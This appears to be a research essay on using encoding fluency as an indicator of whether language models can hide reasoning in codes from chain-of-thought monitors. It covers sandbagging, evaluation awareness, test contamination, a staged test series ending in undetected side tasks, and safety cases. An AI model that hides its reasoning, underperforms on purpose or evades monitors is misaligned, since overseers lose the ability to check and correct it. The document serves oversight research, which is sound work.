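If fluency rose in step with general capability, developers could skip the fluency test and watch an overall score instead. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to check whether reasoning without a chain of thought (no-CoT) follows general capability like this. It compares gains in no-CoT capability with gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. If a new architecture or training method raises no-CoT capability by more than the historical trend predicts, it may be making hidden reasoning easier.

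The same comparison would work for fluency. Suppose past models halved their errors per character with every 10 points on the index. If a new model scores 10 points higher and makes half as many errors, its fluency adds no information beyond its score. If it makes a tenth as many errors, that is only a fifth of the number the index would predict, and the developer should find out why.

Existing fluency scores vary somewhat independently of general capability. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its successor on *Base64Bench*. But such differences may only reflect how much base64 each developer left in the training data, and no study has linked them to evasion. Accuracy on hidden messages hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra, while monitorability fell substantially.

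Davies and Bearman considered 21 candidate indicators for developers to disclose, but encoding fluency was not among them. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on informativeness and on four practical qualities, such as whether a method exists and whether outsiders can verify the result. Fluency would probably do well on the practical qualities. If it scored 5 on each of those and only 2 on informativeness, it would total 22, the same as their top candidate, third-party access to raw chains of thought. It would also beat their chosen measure of readability, which totals 18 but scores 5 on informativeness. An easy test can therefore get a high total even if it reveals little.

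### What a high or low score is worth

Suppose that 5% of models can reason in a code that their monitors miss, and that 95% of these models score high on a fluency test. Suppose also that 60% of the other models score high, because many models can translate a code without being able to reason in it unnoticed. With these figures, which are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, a high score raises the probability that a model can reason unnoticed from 5% to about 8%.

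In a group of 2,000 models, the numbers would be as follows.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can hide reasoning in a code | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Can't | 1,140 | 760 | 1,900 |
| All models | 1,235 | 765 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,235 models with a high score, 95 (about 8%) can hide their reasoning, compared with 5 (about 0.7%) of the 765 with a low score. A high score therefore raises the probability only from 5% to about 8%, while a low score reduces it to about 0.7%.

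Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the score = odds before × P(score | can hide) / P(score | can't hide).

A high score multiplies the odds of hidden reasoning by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A low score multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth. The low score is more informative because fluency is nearly necessary for hidden reasoning but also common without it. Similarly, nearly every getaway driver can drive, but so can most adults, so a suspect's inability to drive is much stronger evidence of innocence than the ability to drive is of guilt.

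As models improve, low scores become rare. Suppose that 99% of the models that can hide their reasoning score high, and 95% of the others do too. A high score then raises the probability that a model can hide its reasoning only from 5.0% to 5.2%. A low score would still cut it to about 1%, but fewer than one model in 20 would get one. Once every frontier model scores high, a high score doesn't change the probability at all. Harder codes can postpone this point if models still score differently on them.

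A low score is also reassuring only if it reflects the model's actual fluency. If refusals or deliberate failures meant that only 70 of the 100 models able to hide their reasoning scored high, the other 30 would be among the 790 low scorers. The rate among low scorers would then be 3.8%, barely below the starting rate of 5%.

A second test of a later step could make a high score much more useful. Suppose the 1,235 high scorers then take a test of computing in the code, and 80% of the models that can hide their reasoning pass, compared with 10% of the others. About 76 models that can hide their reasoning would pass, along with 114 that can't, so 40% of the models that passed both tests would be able to hide their reasoning.

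### What distorts the scores

Fluency scores are hard to distort through grading, because a program marks the answers rather than a grader model. It is harder to make sure that a model shows its full ability and hasn't practised on the test.

A capable model can score below a threshold because it refuses to answer questions. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes, so whether it reached the threshold depended on how refusals were counted. People who test fluency should likewise report both scores, as lower and upper bounds. Developers can narrow the range by testing a version of the model without the usual refusal training, as OpenAI does for some biology tests.

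Safety filters are a separate problem because they can block a request even if the model would have answered it. After the filter paused Sweigart's chat with Claude Opus 4.6, the interface offered to continue with the older Sonnet 4, which also produced only a refusal. If Sonnet 4 had answered, a careless tester might have recorded its score as Opus's. Anthropic suggests on its help page that users explain how and why they are using encoded text. Testers could add the same explanation to every prompt, but filter-free access from the developer would be better. They should also record which model answered and count blocked requests separately from refusals.

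Models can also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to give wrong answers on dangerous subjects, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. Because they were following instructions, this doesn't show that they are inclined to underperform. But Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, which makes it harder to rule out strategic behaviour during tests.

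The main remedy is to train the model briefly on the test before scoring it. Redwood Research considers some training necessary in its own proposed tests because models might sandbag. Schulz warns that a model might resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions that would earn a reward. Fine-tuning on correct translations should be less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on the model finding the right answer itself. But it also teaches the skill, so testers should give a weaker model the same training and compare how quickly both improve. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, some of which might also suit fluency tests.

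Weak elicitation can make an honest model look less able than it is, and different set-ups can produce very different scores for the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, both far above the figures from OpenAI's own test. Differences in the instructions or the length of the reasoning may explain the gap between the two tests. Redwood Research suggests testing at several levels, from a simple prompt through an optimised prompt to fine-tuning. Schulz argues that testers of a widely deployed model must provide every resource a prompt can contain, including detailed hiding schemes, because the model may come across published descriptions of them.

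The same caution applies to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can't reason steganographically. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz calls that conclusion unjustified. The test with secret mathematics problems is good evidence of what Astra does when prompted, but it doesn't show what Astra could do after training.

Finally, a model may have trained on the test, as Astra may have done with the UK AI Security Institute's mathematics problems. OpenAI protects some biology tests by using unpublished questions and laboratory data. Codes are easier to protect because a program can generate a new random alphabet for every test. Testers can also compare a model's scores on an old set of codes and a new set of equal difficulty. If the model does much better on the old set, it has probably trained on that set.

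Developers could also distort a score by training for it. A developer that removed all base64 and rot13 from its training data would lower its model's fluency score, but the model might still learn a private code under pressure from a monitor. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests partly to make such gaming harder. They also expect gaming to make several indicators inconsistent with each other, so a developer shouldn't publish a fluency score alone.

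### A usable test series

To stay comparable from year to year without becoming familiar to the models, a test series could keep the prompts and difficulty fixed and change the codes. Each round would use base64, a shift cipher with a rare shift, a new random alphabet and a new list of code words. The prompt would explain every rule, since the series tests writing in a code rather than breaking one. Half of the text would be ordinary English and half random characters, in several lengths.

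The series would score all six steps from fluency to evasion separately.

| Step | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Decode text without tools or working | Errors per character or code word |
| Write the code | Encode text without tools or working | Errors per character or code word |
| Compute in the code | Solve problems with all written reasoning in the code | Uplift |
| Look innocent | Do the same inside an answer to an unrelated request | Uplift, counting only answers that pass as innocent |
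| Use the chain of thought | Repeat the last two tasks in the chain of thought | Uplift, and how often the model keeps to the code |
| Get past the monitor | Complete a hidden side task | Share of completed side tasks that go undetected |

Each uplift needs two baselines, one with no written reasoning and one with filler as long as the reasoning. It also needs many problems. With 400 problems in each condition and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on an uplift is about 7 percentage points. Using the same problems in each condition should narrow that margin. The problems should vary widely in difficulty so that stronger models don't soon solve them all.

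The monitor should read the same texts with and without the rule. Suppose a model gains 20 points by reasoning in a random alphabet. If the monitor catches 95% of the incriminating steps in that text, the code hides little from it. If it catches 30%, the monitor needs improvement before the developer relies on it. If it catches 95% with the rule and 30% without, its difficulty is finding the rule, and a separate codebreaking tool might help.

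Developers should agree on thresholds and responses before they see the scores. For example, if a model writes a fresh code with fewer than one error per 1,000 characters, the developer could start testing whether it can compute in that code. If the model does clearly better when writing in the code than when writing filler, the developer could train the monitor on such codes. If the model also hides side tasks from the improved monitor, the developer could stop using clean chains of thought as evidence of safety and require other safeguards. Developers would need to adjust the numbers with experience, but without prior agreement, a developer under pressure to release a model could explain away a bad score.

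In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. The card doesn't specify the limit. Redwood Research wants companies to publish such policies, including the evidence they would need to conclude that an architecture hasn't reduced monitorability.

Redwood also proposes third-party reviews about every six months. These would cover internal models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Six months seems too long to wait for the tests themselves, since Astra was released eight weeks after Sol's system card. The reading and writing tests take little enough compute to run many times during training, and the later steps could follow when a model crosses a threshold or a developer changes the training method.

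### Use in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In Schulz's safety case, which is based on CoT monitoring, fluency is relevant only to whether the monitor can see the model's dangerous reasoning, not to whether the model could cause a catastrophe without writing out such reasoning. If a model has low fluency in every tested code, even after fine-tuning, a developer could argue that it can't plan an escape in any of them. If the model is fluent, the developer would have to rely on tests of the later steps.

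Even the argument for the model with low fluency assumes that hidden reasoning requires fluency in the tested codes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how a similar assumption can fail. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming because such harm would require both awareness of its situation and stealth equal to that of the best humans, and tests showed that the model lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers found counterexamples to the claim about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls.

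Similarly, a model with low fluency could still evade its monitor in plain English or with a few code words, and a developer would have to rule these out separately. The reviewers also recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, particularly when the developer is working to improve the capabilities that the case assumes are missing. A case based on low fluency could specify that it expires when a model reaches a set accuracy in a code it has not seen before.

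Developers should also say which parts of the argument they have tested. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling every link in such an argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. In one of the paper's experiments, interventions on a model's internal activity gave some evidence that its stated reasoning about software flaws affected its answers. But a jury of three AI judges, even when given the right answers, assessed that reasoning correctly only 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by always choosing the most common verdict. Evidence that the reasoning affected the answers therefore revealed little about whether a monitor could judge the reasoning.

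By this standard, anyone who sees a high fluency score and concludes that the model can evade its monitor is assuming four of the six steps.

### What developers and the AI Security Institute report

The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, gives the broader argument for tracking such properties. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and judged how likely and serious the main ones were. They found that the chain of thought was the most informative signal for monitoring at the time. They also concluded that oversight in general depends on properties of current models that are likely to erode, and that newer methods, such as examining a model's internal activity, aren't yet mature enough to compensate.

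UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* recommends that developers track and publish changes in the properties that oversight depends on. It adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of these properties. Regular fluency measurements would fit this recommendation, but they would deserve only a small share of the testing effort because there are many other threats.

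Developers publish more about monitorability than they did a year ago, but mostly about the later steps. The monitorability section of OpenAI's system card for Astra covers capability without a chain of thought, controllability, monitor detection rates and attempts to hide long calculations, but it includes no score for reading or writing codes. For the same card, the UK AI Security Institute tested mathematics without written reasoning, controllability and the legibility of Astra's reasoning. It also checked whether API users could see summaries of that reasoning, and found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability because it had not directly tested whether the model could evade monitors.

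Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five indicators. All three companies fully disclosed how much the chain of thought helps the monitor, but only partly disclosed the other four, which are access to reasoning and architecture, readability, faithfulness, and detection of harmful behaviour. The companies define and measure the indicators differently, so outsiders can't easily compare models across companies. A shared set of codes would be easier to standardise than these indicators.

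This emphasis on the later steps makes sense for frontier models, because a developer that already measures whether its model evades a monitor learns less from knowing whether the model can write base64. Fluency tests would be more useful for unfinished and smaller models, some of which would still get low scores. They could also help outsiders who can't see raw chains of thought.

### A study that would validate the indicator

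To find out whether fluency predicts evasion, researchers would have to measure fluency in many models and later test directly how well those models, or their successors, evade monitors. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measuring monitoring performance could help identify what makes AI systems easier or harder to monitor. Its side-task tests, or OpenAI's, could be used to measure evasion. Researchers would use one fixed monitor to track changes in the models, and an up-to-date monitor to see whether better monitors make up for those changes.

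The analysis could be a simple regression:

later evasion = a + b × general capability + c × no-CoT capability + d × fluency.

If d is close to zero, fluency adds little to the other two measures. If it is clearly positive, researchers should check whether the formula also predicts evasion in models they didn't use to fit it. They should also analyze each code separately, since fluency in fresh codes might predict evasion even if fluency in base64 doesn't.

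The study would need more models than most comparisons in this field include. Researchers would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly strong link between fluency and later evasion (a partial correlation of 0.5), and nearly 90 if the correlation were 0.3. Several models from one developer provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share training data and methods. The study would also provide measured figures to replace the invented ones in the Bayesian example.

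Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that fluency makes evasion easier. To test that, researchers could take two copies of a small model, train one to write several codes fluently, and give the other the same amount of unrelated training. They would then put both under the same pressure to hide their reasoning from a monitor. If the fluent copy learned to hide it sooner, lack of fluency was probably part of what slowed the other copy. If both took about equally long, something other than fluency was limiting them.
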